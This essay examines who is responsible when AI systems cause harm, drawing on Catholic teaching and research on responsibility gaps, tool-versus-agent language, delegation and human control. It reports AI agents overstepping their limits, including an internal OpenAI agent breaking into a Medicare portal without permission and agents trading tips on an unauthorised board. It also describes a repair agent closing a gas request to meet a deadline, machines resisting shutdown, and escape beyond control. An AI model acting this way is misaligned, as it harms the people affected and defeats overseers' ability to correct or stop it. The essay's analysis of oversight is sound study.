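A warning makes a later harm foreseeable only if it identifies the kind of harm closely enough that a reasonable person could do something about it. Someone who says that all technology ends in disaster has not done this, just as a neighbour who dislikes cattle has not warned an owner about his ox. The reports on the attack on Hugging Face easily meet this standard because they describe what the agents did and under what conditions. Forecasts of human extinction are harder to judge because experts disagree about them so widely, but that disagreement is a poor excuse for not looking into the matter. If half of the engineers consulted say that a bridge is unsafe, an official who opens it without investigating further cannot claim that its collapse was unforeseeable.

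If knowledge increases blame, a company might prefer not to test its agents, or not to record what it finds. The Catechism's standard includes what a person *should* have known, so a company that avoids learning whether its agents could cause harm is negligent about that too. However, outsiders may find deliberate ignorance hard to prove, so a company that tests honestly and publishes the results can look guiltier than a competitor that never tested.

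### Surprises, crowds and scapegoats

Blame cannot always be traced back to an earlier choice. Some harm is unforeseeable, and according to both the Catechism and Matthias, nobody is to blame for it. Whether harm counts as foreseeable depends on how specifically it is described. Nobody could have foreseen that the repair agent would close a request about gas after writing to the tenant at three in the morning. But if foreseeing that something might go wrong were enough for blame, everyone who uses a computer would be to blame for any harm that followed. A sensible description lies in between. The letting company could foresee that an agent with a deadline might close requests without getting the repairs done, and that some repairs are urgent. Considering those two risks would have been enough to make somebody take the gas and electricity requests out of the pile.

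A different difficulty arises when many people are involved. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a self-driving car whose behaviour depends on the driver, the carmaker, two software suppliers, data from other drivers, and several public agencies. Each person involved can point to the others. But one person's blame does not shrink because others are also to blame, so AI could produce too many responsible people rather than too few. If ten clerks each notice the gas request and leave it to the other nine, each may be fully at fault.

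That works only if each of the ten did something wrong. Someone who answered a question about passwords on a public forum in 2014 may have contributed, through the training data, to what an AI agent can do today, but he had no reason to withhold the answer. Aquinas's question about who had been entrusted with the helm helps narrow down who is responsible, because somebody put the parts together and decided to run the result. If no one had the job of watching it, the people who should have given someone that job are at fault.

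It helps less with the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because there no one puts the parts together. Paragraph 1735 also allows a partial excuse for the owner of the letting company, who is under pressure to keep up with her rivals. Tracing the blame back then leads to thousands of small faults, some hardly faults at all. They don't add up to anything on the scale of the result, so the gap in responsibility seems real to me in this case.

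People who cannot find the right person to blame may settle for the nearest one. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), compares this to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, a human operator with little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the reputation of the system and its builders. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the aircraft. Much of the discussion afterwards was about pilot error, even though reliance on automation had weakened the pilots' skills before they had to take over in an emergency.

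Elish's point counts against applying the religious principle carelessly. If someone must always take responsibility, a company can hire a person to do so. Suppose the letting company pays a night clerk to approve the agent's messages, gives him six seconds for each, and dismisses him after the accident. The company would have a human in the loop and a responsible person, but it would have treated him unjustly. Sparrow foresaw the same injustice to commanders, who would take the punishment because somebody had to.

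The older texts handle this case better than the slogan does. Aquinas excuses a helmsman who was unable to steer, and the clerk, who had six seconds for each message, had no real control either. The Catechism holds a person responsible for a harm only if he could have avoided it. By both standards, the blame belongs to whoever designed the clerk's job. The clerk may still owe the tenant an account of what he saw that night, because a person can be answerable for something without deserving blame for it.

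### An agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026, one of OpenAI's agents broke into a website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister later gave to parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent was an internal one and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. Then it found a way to make the server for Medicare's statistics portal carry out its instructions without a password. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information.

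| Date in 2026 (eastern Australia) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 a.m. | The agent gets into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Government staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal is vulnerable |
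| 6 October | OpenAI apologises at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney |

The silence after the breach is much easier to judge than the breach itself. OpenAI knew about the breach by 12 August and could have sent an email on any of the next 29 days, so both of Matthias's conditions hold and there is no responsibility gap. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the hearing that the company had first wanted to understand more of the facts, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. That would be a fair reason for a delay of a few days, but Kwon didn't offer it as a full excuse and said that OpenAI should have told the people affected much sooner. The silence also meets Aquinas's test for responsibility, because the company could have acted and ought to have.

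KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes Kwon's explanation of why nobody had gone straight to a minister. People at OpenAI "were thinking about this as a technical situation", he said, and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. This closely fits the gap in active responsibility that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe. Competent people saw a fault in a server and looked for the person in charge of it, but they do not seem to have thought of the public whose health system it was.

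Responsibility for the breach itself is harder to assign. Nobody had told the agent to break in, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have known about it for weeks. Matthias could call this a responsibility gap, and he could add that people cannot supervise a machine that works at such a scale, since OpenAI discovered the breach only by going back over billions of runs. But Kwon also told the committee that OpenAI now monitors models in training as they run, and that an alarm goes off if one uses the internet improperly. If such an alarm was feasible in June, OpenAI could have supervised the agent and did not. However, a precaution taken after an accident does not prove that leaving it out beforehand was negligent. The stronger evidence is that, before the breach, people at OpenAI decided to give the agent a route to the internet and an open-ended research task without the company's normal safeguards.

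Whether the decision was culpable depends on what OpenAI could foresee on 19 June, three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Researchers had known for years that trained agents pursue things nobody wanted, but a game character ignoring a coin is very different from a break-in at a government portal. From what is public, OpenAI in June looks more like the owner of an ox from a breed with a bad reputation than the owner of an ox that had already gored somebody. That judgement would change if its staff had seen warning signs in earlier tests, and outsiders don't know whether they had.

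By autumn the comparison is less favorable to OpenAI. KBC reports that in the week before the hearing, the company alerted the state government of New South Wales to another hack, this time within 48 hours. The quicker warning was an improvement. But by then OpenAI had published a long report on its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and it also knew about Medicare. If an agent broke out again in those weeks, OpenAI was in the position of an owner who had already been warned, and who was now keeping watch but still failed to contain it.

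Tigard could point to the hearing as evidence for his view. The committee didn't need a theory of machine agency to find somebody to question, and Kwon apologized, explained the delay and promised improvements. However, he had flown in to speak for the company. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, declined to appear. The published accounts do not name whoever decided to run the agent without the usual safeguards. Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not written, so the public could hold the company to account only because it had chosen to report itself.

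Elish asks who might be blamed unfairly. The obvious candidates are the government staff who checked the inbox once a day and so found the email about 36 hours late. The Australian government can reasonably ask why nobody looked sooner and why the portal was open to such a trick. But OpenAI sent the news 83 days after the breach, to an address meant for tips from the public. It would be absurd to blame the staff for their delay more than OpenAI for its own delay and choice of address.

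### Blame, liability and repair

When Australians ask whether OpenAI is responsible, they may mean that it did wrong, that a court could make it pay or punish it, or that it ought to put things right. These often go together, but each can be true without the others.

Moral blame requires fault, which depends on what people knew and could have done. Legal liability does not always require fault, because lawmakers can impose *strict liability*, under which someone has to pay for a harm even if she took every care. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes his responsibility gap look wider than it is, because a parliament can close the legal part by statute without settling the moral part. Criminal law is harder to adapt. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite the American legal scholar Ryan Calo, who points out that its usual assumptions about intention and foreseeability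 may not fit a system with unpredictable behaviour. At the time of the hearing, the Australian government was still considering whether the breach had broken any law and whether to introduce a duty to report such incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome. Such a duty would set a deadline for companies in future cases, but it would not change how wrong the silence in August was.

Making the AI system itself legally liable, as some lawyers have proposed, would settle who pays only if the system owned something.

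Someone can have a duty to repair harm without being to blame for it. Under a rule in Exodus, if one man's ox kills another's and nobody had reason to expect it, the two owners sell the surviving ox and split the money, and they split the dead ox too. Neither has done wrong, but they share the loss. If the owner knew that his ox had a habit of goring, he must replace the dead animal in full. In the same way, the letting company should pay the tenant's hospital bill even if an inquiry finds that it took every reasonable care, because the company was the one running the agent for its own benefit.

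OpenAI has begun some repairs. It told the hearing that it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, and Information Age reports that it is spending over US$500,000 a day searching its records for more. These efforts don't show how much blame it deserves, since a careful company might do the same. The government can patch the portal, but nothing can undo the roughly twelve weeks in which it didn't know that an agent had broken in.

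### When nobody is left to answer

The discussion so far has assumed that after an accident there is someone to question, someone who is owed an answer, and usually something to repair. After an irreversible loss of control, these may be missing. If a system has copied itself beyond anyone's reach, the people who released it can still confess, but they cannot stop it. If the worst forecasts came true, no one would be left alive to hear a confession.

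If an AI system killed everyone, the people who had read the warnings and gone ahead would still be to blame, just as a captain who drowns with his passengers is still to blame for not slowing down. A Southern Baptist could add that God will judge them, which for a believer is the most serious accounting there is. But neither the blame nor the judgment does anything for the families the captain's passengers leave behind, and after the AI disaster no families would be alive.

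Liability fails even sooner, because a company can lose no more than it owns. Once the damage from a possible disaster exceeds that amount, further damage adds nothing to what the company stands to pay. The same is true of its insurer. The threat of having to pay for carelessness therefore gets weaker, relative to the harm, as the harm grows.

In a milder and slower loss of control, people might be alive and comfortable but have no official who could explain a decision and no court that could reverse it. The Catechism's account of negligence would still be correct, but nobody could act on it.

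In these cases, only active responsibility, the kind taken before the harm, can do any good. A developer may sincerely promise to take full responsibility if his system escapes forever, but by then he would be unable to do so.

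## Does calling AI a tool hide the danger, or does calling it an agent excuse its makers?

People can prevent a harm only if they expect it and know that preventing it is their job. Critics of calling AI a "tool" say the word leads people to expect the wrong kind of harm, while critics of calling it an "agent" say that word leads people to blame the machine rather than its makers.

### The charge against "tool"

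Most tools do nothing until somebody picks them up. If a tool does harm, the person holding it was malicious or clumsy, or the tool was broken. Someone who thinks of AI this way will guard against criminals, dictators and careless staff. She may not think to ask what the system could do when nobody is using it, even if it is working properly and everybody means well.

In *Nexus* (2024), the historian Yuval Noah Harari calls AI an agent, not a tool, because it can make decisions and come up with new ideas by itself. He argues that people decided how to use every earlier invention, and writes that "knives and bombs do not themselves decide whom to kill".

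In a 2025 speech, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, objected to describing AI as a tool. He compared the public to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom and wants to hear that they are only clothes on a chair, but when the light goes on, the shapes are alive. He complained that some people spend a great deal of money persuading others that AI is just a tool, and he called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". One of his examples was the boat that went in circles collecting targets, which he had written about at OpenAI almost ten years earlier.

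Andrea Tornielli, the Vatican's editorial director, uses the kind of language that Clark objects to. In *AI*, an editorial introducing *Antiqua et Nova* in the Vatican newspaper, Tornielli (2025) called AI a tool that performs tasks but does not think. He wrote that it remains a "machine" and that moral responsibility remains with those who design and use it. He then listed what people must prevent, including exploitation, social control, the enrichment of a few at the expense of the many, and the use of machines to choose whom to kill in war. Each of these involves someone misusing AI. He left out the note's warning that people's control over these systems may diminish. A short editorial has to leave something out, but a reader who knew the note only from Tornielli's would have no reason to worry about a well-meant system.

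Leo XIV came closer to stating the assumption outright in June 2025. In a message to a conference on AI in Rome, published by the Holy See Press Office (2025), he repeated Francis's phrase that AI is "above all else a tool" and added that tools draw much of their ethical force "from the intentions of the individuals that wield them". Castellano Lubov (2025) reports in *Pope Leo* that he also mentioned the danger of people misusing AI for selfish gain or to stir up conflict. But the letting company's intention, to get through its repairs by Friday, was fine, and an inspector who examined nothing else would have approved the plan. Leo did write "much of", which leaves room for other sources of danger, and in the same message he worried about what AI might do to children's intellectual and neurological development. A well-meaning parent could cause that harm, but it would still come from how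 people use AI, not from a system doing something its users never wanted.

*AI Is a Tool, Not a Soul*, a November 2025 commentary in Hindustan Times, goes further and argues that policymakers should treat AI as a tool, under the same ethical strictures as all other tools. The only alternative it considers is that AI is a being with rights. It therefore overlooks the systems that worry safety researchers, which have no soul or rights but can act on their own. The strictures on other tools also vary widely. A screwdriver needs no licence, while a crane needs a trained operator and regular inspections, so the comparison with other tools gives governments little guidance.

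### Does the word have that effect?

Calling AI a tool doesn't seem to have hidden the danger from Pope Leo XIV. In August 2026 he asked whether people would be able to control these machines in future, then called for an ethics to accompany "the use of these tools", according to the Italian text quoted in TGCOM24's *Papa Leone XIV*. On 30 October he posted "Machines are tools, not persons" in a series of remarks on AI. He also wrote that a reliable system is worth more than an exceptionally powerful one "whose consequences cannot be adequately foreseen or controlled", according to NDTV's *Pope Leo XIV Says AI Must Remain A Tool Under Human Supervision* (2026).

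In the October sentence, Leo uses "tools" in contrast to "persons". He is denying that machines have a certain moral and legal standing, and he says nothing about how active they are. People easily lose that contrast when they repeat the sentence. A listener who remembers only that the pope called AI a tool may assume that it is as passive as a hammer.

Harari's contrast also has a weakness. His argument about danger needs "decide" to mean only that the machine selects among options without asking anyone, as the letting company's agent did all night. But he puts it beside a person's decision to kill, so a listener could easily conclude that the machine now makes decisions of that kind, and so accept a claim about moral agency that the argument doesn't require.

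Some people in AI safety have used "tool" in a stricter sense, as the name of a design. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012). A tool in his sense works out an answer and shows it to a person, who decides whether to act on it. Google Maps, for example, suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. The letting company could have bought a tool of this kind, such as a program that ranked the 400 requests by urgency and left the emails to the staff. It bought an agent instead, so if the manager had then told her staff that AI is a tool, she would have misdescribed the program the company bought.

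The writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that such tools will lose out to agents, because customers prefer software that finishes the job. If he is right, "AI is a tool" will become less true in Karnofsky's sense as companies buy more agents, but no less true in Leo's.

### The charge against "agent"

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. The letter warned of "digital minds" that not even their creators could control. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had written a critical paper on language models, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, replied within days with *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the "AI pause" letter* (2023). They wrote that the harms of AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations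 deploying automated systems". The harms they named were the exploitation of workers, the taking of data on a massive scale and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted the companies that build such systems to be responsible for their products' output, and they thought that talk of powerful minds drew attention away from those companies.

The wording of a sentence can excuse an AI's makers without anyone intending it. "The agent closed the gas request" is true of the repair case, but it leaves out the company. A newspaper that calls the agent "rogue" goes further, because the word suggests that the agent broke away from the company in charge of it and that the company was its first victim.

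Gebru and her colleagues would not be reassured by Clark's speech. Calling a company's product a mysterious creature makes the company seem like an explorer who found it in a forest, when in fact the company spent billions making it. It also makes the product sound more impressive. But Clark wasn't asking for less scrutiny, since he told his listeners to force companies like his to share data about the effects of their systems. Someone can call AI a creature and still want to hold its makers to account, though it's unclear whether the public will do both.

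Leo XIV made a legal version of the charge on 30 October 2026, at a meeting that the Future of Life Institute organised with the Pontifical Academy for Life. Arab News quotes him as saying that some people now propose to give AI systems rights, or even *legal personhood*, which would let them own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. He said this risked obscuring human responsibility and "leaving those who suffer harm to confront a faceless entity". His argument was very like that of Gebru and her colleagues, who had criticised the institute's letter.

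The newsletter Letters from Leo, which campaigns openly for the pope's views, reads "faceless entity" as a reference to companies that want to avoid liability. It cites the case of Megan Garcia, whom Leo had met the previous November and whose 14-year-old son died in 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot. The newsletter argues that if the law treated the chatbot as a person with rights, its maker could answer a mother who asked who did this without naming a human being. This is an interpretation, since Leo didn't mention her case or any company in the quoted passage. It fits the rest of the speech well enough, because he also asked for appropriate remedies for any harm that AI causes, according to the Associated Press' *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race is need for institutional*.

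### Would legal personhood shield anyone?

Calling AI an agent could excuse the people responsible for it. A company is already a legal person, so if a letting company goes bankrupt, an injured tenant usually can't collect from its shareholders. Suppose the law also let the company register its AI repair agent as a separate legal person with ten pounds in its account. The company would argue that the tenant should sue the agent, and she could collect only the ten pounds.

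Lawmakers could instead require every such agent to carry insurance and keep the company liable for anything the insurance doesn't cover. The tenant might then get her money sooner than she would by suing a landlord with good lawyers. She still wouldn't get an explanation from anyone who had made a decision, which is the part of accountability that Leo emphasizes with the word "faceless." Tenants who complain to large companies can have trouble getting such an explanation too.

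Rights don't have to shift responsibility in the same way. Many countries forbid cruelty to dogs, and the owner still pays when a dog bites somebody. A law that protected an AI system from certain treatment could likewise leave its operator's liability unchanged. Leo's argument is therefore much stronger against legal personhood than against rights in general.

Leo's argument against AI rights also depends on his belief, quoted from his encyclical, that AI systems don't feel joy or pain. If a machine could suffer, the difficulty its rights created for accident victims wouldn't be a good enough reason to ignore that suffering. Someone who is unsure whether machines can suffer can accept his warning about victims, but not as a complete case against rights.

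### What people do when they delegate

Experiments can show whether people use machines to avoid responsibility, at least in small matters. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nils Köbis and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, participants saw a die roll and reported the number. They earned more money for a higher number, so they had a reason to report a six when the die showed a two.

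Some participants reported the number themselves. Others had a machine report it, and they instructed the machine in different ways. One group wrote rules stating which number to report for each roll. Another chose a set of examples for the machine to learn from, some honest and some not. A third group only set a goal on a dial that ran from maximum accuracy to maximum profit.

| How participants reported the roll | Share who were honest |
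|---|---|
| By themselves | About 95 per cent |
| Through explicit rules for a machine | About 75 per cent |
| Through a goal for a machine | 12 to 16 per cent |

A participant who writes "if the die shows two, report six" can see that she is telling a lie, whereas one who turns a dial toward profit can tell herself that she only asked for good results. A manager might type "clear the backlog by Friday" with the same excuse, half aware of how the agent could do it.

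Köbis and colleagues also compared language models with human assistants given the same kind of instructions. The models were more likely to carry out an order to cheat as much as possible, which many of the people refused. Explicit prohibitions on cheating in the task reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. Delegating to a machine can thus make a wrong act easier, because the employer doesn't have to spell it out and no employee has the chance to refuse.

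These results support the non-transfer rule, since they show how readily people use a machine to avoid responsibility when it suits them. They are weaker evidence about wording, because Köbis and colleagues varied how people gave instructions but did not test whether calling the machine a tool or an agent made a difference. Participants also did not lose control of the machines, which produced the dishonest profits they had, in effect, asked for.

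### Who gets the blame

Minjoo Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, tested whether people shift blame to an AI system when they see a mind in it. Participants read scenarios in which an AI system had done something wrong, based on real cases such as software that put racist labels on photographs. They rated how much of a mind the system had and how much they blamed it, its programmer, the company and others. In some experiments, Joo encouraged them to see a mind in the system by giving it a name, an age, a height and a hobby.

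People who saw more of a mind in the system blamed it more. Participants blamed the company less when Joo had them divide the blame among everyone involved, but not when they rated each party separately.

Part of the reason is that participants are dividing a fixed number of points. In an invented example, a participant has 100 points and gives 10 to the machine, 60 to the company and 30 to the programmer. If she decides that the machine deserves 30, she has to take 20 points from the others. If she rated each one separately, she could blame the machine more without blaming the company less.

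Separate ratings are closer to how moral blame works, because several people can each be fully at fault, like the clerks who all ignored the gas request. But people sometimes divide blame into shares. Courts in many countries split damages between defendants in proportion to their fault, and a newspaper headline has little room to name more than one culprit. In those settings, blaming the machine could reduce the blame placed on the company. Calling the machine an agent is therefore riskier in a court that apportions damages than in a conversation about who did wrong.

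Joo's result also doesn't show that the word "agent" alone causes the shift. Giving a system a hobby makes it seem much more human than calling it an agent does. A fairer test would change only that word and keep the rest of the story the same.

Gabriel Lima, Nina Grgić-Hlača and Meeyoung Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, found that when an algorithm does harm, people can blame the AI system, its designers and its users at the same time. In three studies with 1,153 participants, people blamed designers and users more if they considered the system unfair or the harm serious. Those considerations had little or no effect on how much they blamed the system itself. That depended mainly on whether they thought it was appropriate to blame a machine.

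This finding somewhat favors people who call AI an agent. The participants seem to have judged the machine separately, and their judgement of the humans still followed the facts of the case. But the researchers explicitly asked them about the designers. In ordinary life no one reminds readers to consider the designers, and Gebru and her colleagues complained about that omission.

None of these experiments tests the claim that calling AI a tool hides the danger. Researchers could test it by giving two groups the same description of a repair program, calling it a tool for one and an agent for the other, and asking each which precautions it would take. If the claim is right, the "tool" group would put more effort than the "agent" group into checking who has the password, and less into trying the program on ten requests first.

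Studies of other metaphors suggest that the effect may be small or hard to find. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky (2011) described crime in an imaginary city as either a beast or a virus. Readers of the beast version were more inclined to propose catching and punishing criminals, while readers of the virus version were more inclined to propose social reforms. But in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Gerard Steen and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment with added control conditions and found no effect of the metaphor. People who are sure that the word "tool" makes the public complacent about AI are therefore guessing, though not foolishly.

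### Wordings that keep both points

A better phrase would make clear that the system can do things nobody chose and that someone is still responsible for it. In his encyclical, Leo XIV calls AI "a valuable tool that requires vigilance", which at least suggests caution. The vigilance he describes in that passage is mostly about people's own habits. He warns them against relying on AI too much, mistaking its answers for objective ones, and feeling that a chatbot's sympathy comes from a real person. This is good advice for someone using a chatbot, but it wouldn't have helped the letting company, whose staff weren't talking to the agent at all.

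The speech of 30 October took up an older phrase of Francis's, which Terris' *IA, il monito di Leone XIV* gives as a tool "fascinating and terrible at the same time". The adjectives add a warning without identifying the danger. People might describe a surgeon's saw the same way, though it can't act on its own.

Calling AI "a hazardous product that acts" is more informative. "Product" implies a manufacturer, and people already expect manufacturers to test their goods, warn customers and recall dangerous ones. "Acts" implies that a customer's good intentions and strong password are not enough to make it safe. Gebru and her colleagues could accept most of this phrase, since they used the word "products" themselves.

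However, the agents that broke into the Medicare portal and Hugging Face weren't products in the ordinary sense, because OpenAI was running them internally and nobody had bought them. A law about products might not apply until the sale, when some of the harm has already happened. Calling a trained system a product could also excuse the customer too easily, because the system's behaviour depends heavily on the instructions and permissions it gets. The firm that built the repair agent didn't set the Friday deadline. And "hazardous" doesn't fit the slow loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe, where each piece of software does its job well.

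Comparing AI to an animal in somebody's keeping, such as an ox, draws on very old law. Nobody thinks an ox is either inert or a moral agent. The comparison makes the keeper's duties clear, but it is less useful for working out the maker's responsibility, because nobody designs an ox. It also invites people to imagine that AI has feelings, which Leo would reject, and it understates what an AI system can do, such as write to a volunteer under an invented name to gain access to something.

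Lawyers also use "agent" to mean someone who acts on behalf of another, the *principal*, who is generally bound by what the agent does within the authority given. Calling the repair program an agent in this sense would immediately raise the question of whose agent it is. But the principal can sometimes escape liability if the agent acts outside that authority, for instance when a delivery driver takes the van on a long trip of his own. A company would make the same argument when its AI agent did what nobody wanted, which is the case people most need the legal meaning to cover.

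Writers may find it easier to name whoever ran the system than to choose between "tool" and "agent". "The letting company ran an agent that closed a gas request" is only a few words longer than the version without the company, and it makes clear who ran the system and what the system did without requiring a view on souls. Writers can do the same with "tool" by saying that the company ran a tool that sent emails all night, although readers may find that a strange thing for a tool to do. This works only if somebody knows whose agent it was. For almost three months after the break-in at Medicare, no one in the Australian government could have named the operator.

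## Does the principle require that people can oversee and stop AI systems?

If people know who ran a system, they know whom to question after an accident, but that doesn't help them prevent one. The letting company could sign every email its repair agent sends and still have no way to stop it from sending another. The religious principle forbids this only if being responsible for a system requires being able to control it.

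### From answering to stopping

In its simplest form, the argument runs as follows.

1. People must answer for what AI systems do.
2. Nobody can answer for what they cannot understand, correct or stop.
3. So people must keep those abilities or not use the system.

The religious documents state the first premise in various forms and come close to stating the second. In paragraph 105 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV writes that opaque processes make it harder to assign responsibility and correct errors. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* makes much the same observation in paragraph 44. Neither passage says that opacity makes these tasks impossible, and neither mentions stopping a system.

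The Vatican asks in paragraph 46 for algorithms that are trustworthy, secure, robust and transparent, and Leo asks in paragraph 106 for independent oversight and informed users. For AI in general, neither document says what a company should do if it cannot provide these things, so the reader has to add that it should leave the system switched off.

The premise about what nobody can answer for is also false if "answer for" means "deserve blame for". A company cannot escape blame by building a system that nobody can stop, just as the driver could not escape it by skipping his brake service.

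The premise is true if "answer for" means doing what Leo includes in accountability, such as monitoring decisions, challenging them and repairing the harm they cause. The letting company's manager could have apologised sincerely on Thursday afternoon, but she could not have corrected anything while the emails kept going out.

The argument therefore needs a further premise: someone with a duty must not knowingly give up the means of carrying it out. A babysitter may not take a sleeping pill while looking after a child, even if she offers to accept all the blame for what happens. None of the documents states this premise about AI, but it fits the Catholic account of negligence, and few people would reject it. The premise also rules out the insured company's plan to run its agent unsupervised and pay for the damage later.

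How much control people need over something they start depends on how well they know what it will do and how bad the worst outcome could be. A nurse can't remove a vaccine once she has injected it, but nobody considers her irresponsible, because trials on thousands of people have shown what the vaccine does. The added premise therefore can't mean that people may start only what they can stop. But even the designers of AI systems understand them only partly, as Leo admits, so people need more control over an AI agent than over a vaccine.

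Both documents welcome many uses of AI, so "understand" can't mean complete understanding either, since nobody completely understands any modern AI system. A shepherd doesn't know how his dog's brain works, but he knows what excites the dog, what it looks like before it bites, and which whistle brings it back.

Stopping a system can also do harm. If someone switches off the repair agent while it is moving forty boiler appointments, forty tenants may be left without one. A company that wants to be able to stop its agent needs another way to get the work done while it is off.

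### Weapons

On weapons, the religious authors themselves conclude that the principle requires human control. Pope Francis distinguished between choosing and deciding in his address on 14 June 2024 to the leaders of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies (Holy See Press Office, *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia*, 2024). He said that a machine makes a technical choice among several possibilities, using fixed criteria or statistics, while a person can also decide, which takes practical wisdom. Francis wanted people always to make the decisions, and he asked for "proper human control" over the choices of AI programs because "human dignity itself depends on it".

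He then asked the leaders to reconsider developing lethal autonomous weapons and ultimately to ban their use. "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being," he said. The leaders did not agree to a ban. According to PBS's *Pope Francis will be first pontiff to address G7 summit*, they recognised the need for a framework for "responsible development and use" and encouraged states to comply with international law.

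In the same speech, Francis said that the good use of advanced AI will "not be fully under the control of either the users or the programmers". He thought this especially likely because AI programs would soon communicate directly with each other to improve their performance. Two years later, OpenAI's agents were exchanging tips on their unauthorised message board. Francis did not conclude that people should avoid such systems. He may have thought that "proper" control requires less than full control, but he didn't say how much less.

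In paragraph 99 of its note, the Vatican adds that remote-controlled weapons have already weakened people's sense of the devastation these weapons cause and of their own responsibility for it. It also fears that autonomous weapons make it easier to start a war, which should be a last resort. In paragraph 100, it repeats Francis's call to ban autonomous weapons because they lack the human capacity for moral judgement.

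Leo XIV goes further in paragraph 198 of the encyclical, where he rejects talk of "artificial moral agents" that might tell right from wrong more consistently than a person. He writes that moral judgement involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognising the other as a person. He concludes that "it is not permissible to entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems".

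This argument differs from the one about control because it would forbid an autonomous weapon even if its operator understood it perfectly and could stop it at any moment. The machine would still be making a decision that requires a conscience.

Tests might show that such a weapon kills fewer civilians than frightened young soldiers do. Under Leo's reasoning, this would not count in the weapon's favour, which is hard to accept if the tests are sound. But an army could get much of the benefit by having a soldier decide whether to fire and letting the machine block shots at civilians. Leo leaves room for this, since he also wants people to instil values and sound judgement in AI systems and to let AI models set appropriate boundaries. Letting the machine block a shot would not give it the decision to kill. The compromise fails only where a soldier has no time to decide.

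Leo returns to the argument about control in paragraphs 199 and 200, where he sets out criteria and requirements for AI in war. Most of them have counterparts for peaceful uses of AI.

| What Leo asks for in war | A counterpart for the repair agent |
|---|---|
| A chain of responsibility that others can identify and verify, from design to use | A record of who set the deadline and who connected the email |
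| Speed is never the supreme reason for an irreversible decision | Nobody closes a gas request because it is nearly Friday |
| Target selection that does not confuse civilians with combatants | A way to separate dangerous faults from dripping taps |
| The possibility of reconstructing how a decision came about | A log of every message and every closed request |
| Effective, self-aware and responsible human control over lethal force | A trained member of staff decides what to do about gas |

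Leo also asks for an international framework to curb the arms race in these technologies. Such a framework matters for weapons because an army may give up human control if it expects its enemy to do so.

### How far "irreversible" reaches

The ban in paragraph 198 seems to me to extend beyond weapons, although Leo does not spell this out. The words "or otherwise" have to add something to "lethal", and he writes "artificial systems" rather than "weapons". His reason, that machines lack a conscience, also applies outside war, for example in a hospital. A strict reader could still limit the ban to weapons, because it appears under the heading "Weapons and artificial intelligence", and when Leo mentions irreversible decisions again in the next paragraph, he means decisions in war.

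Leo presumably means decisions that could do grave and irreparable harm. Taken literally, the wider reading would forbid almost everything, even sending an email or letting a thermostat burn gas, because neither can be undone.

Even then, a decision can become irreversible over time. The company could have reopened the gas request with one click on Tuesday, but by Wednesday night the tenant was in hospital. A rule that requires human approval only for irreversible steps would not have covered closing the request, unless somebody had noticed that it would become irreversible within a day.

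General-purpose AI agents raise a further difficulty because nobody specifies in advance which decisions they will make. An agent that can use the internet and run code can publish a stranger's medical records, even if nobody asked it to. Its operator could argue that he entrusted it only with research. Leo's wording in paragraph 103 suggests a reply, since he objects to giving an algorithm "in practice" the power to judge who is worthy. If an operator gives an agent the means to do something irreparable, can foresee that it might, and adds no check to prevent it, he has in practice left the decision to the agent.

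The ban on entrusting irreversible decisions to machines gives a Catholic good reason to oppose releasing a system that could foreseeably escape human control for good. The ban does not directly cover the release, because people make that decision. But if the system did escape, it would make irreversible decisions that nobody could overrule. It would be odd to forbid people to hand over one such decision but allow them to risk handing over all of them.

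It helps much less against the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because nobody in that scenario entrusts an irreversible decision to a machine at any single point.

### Why a stop button is not enough

A company that accepts the argument so far may need to do more than fit its system with a stop button. In a 1951 radio talk, the computing pioneer Alan Turing imagined keeping intelligent machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments". This works only if the machine does not interfere with its power switch, and the coffee-fetching robot that disables its switch shows why it might.

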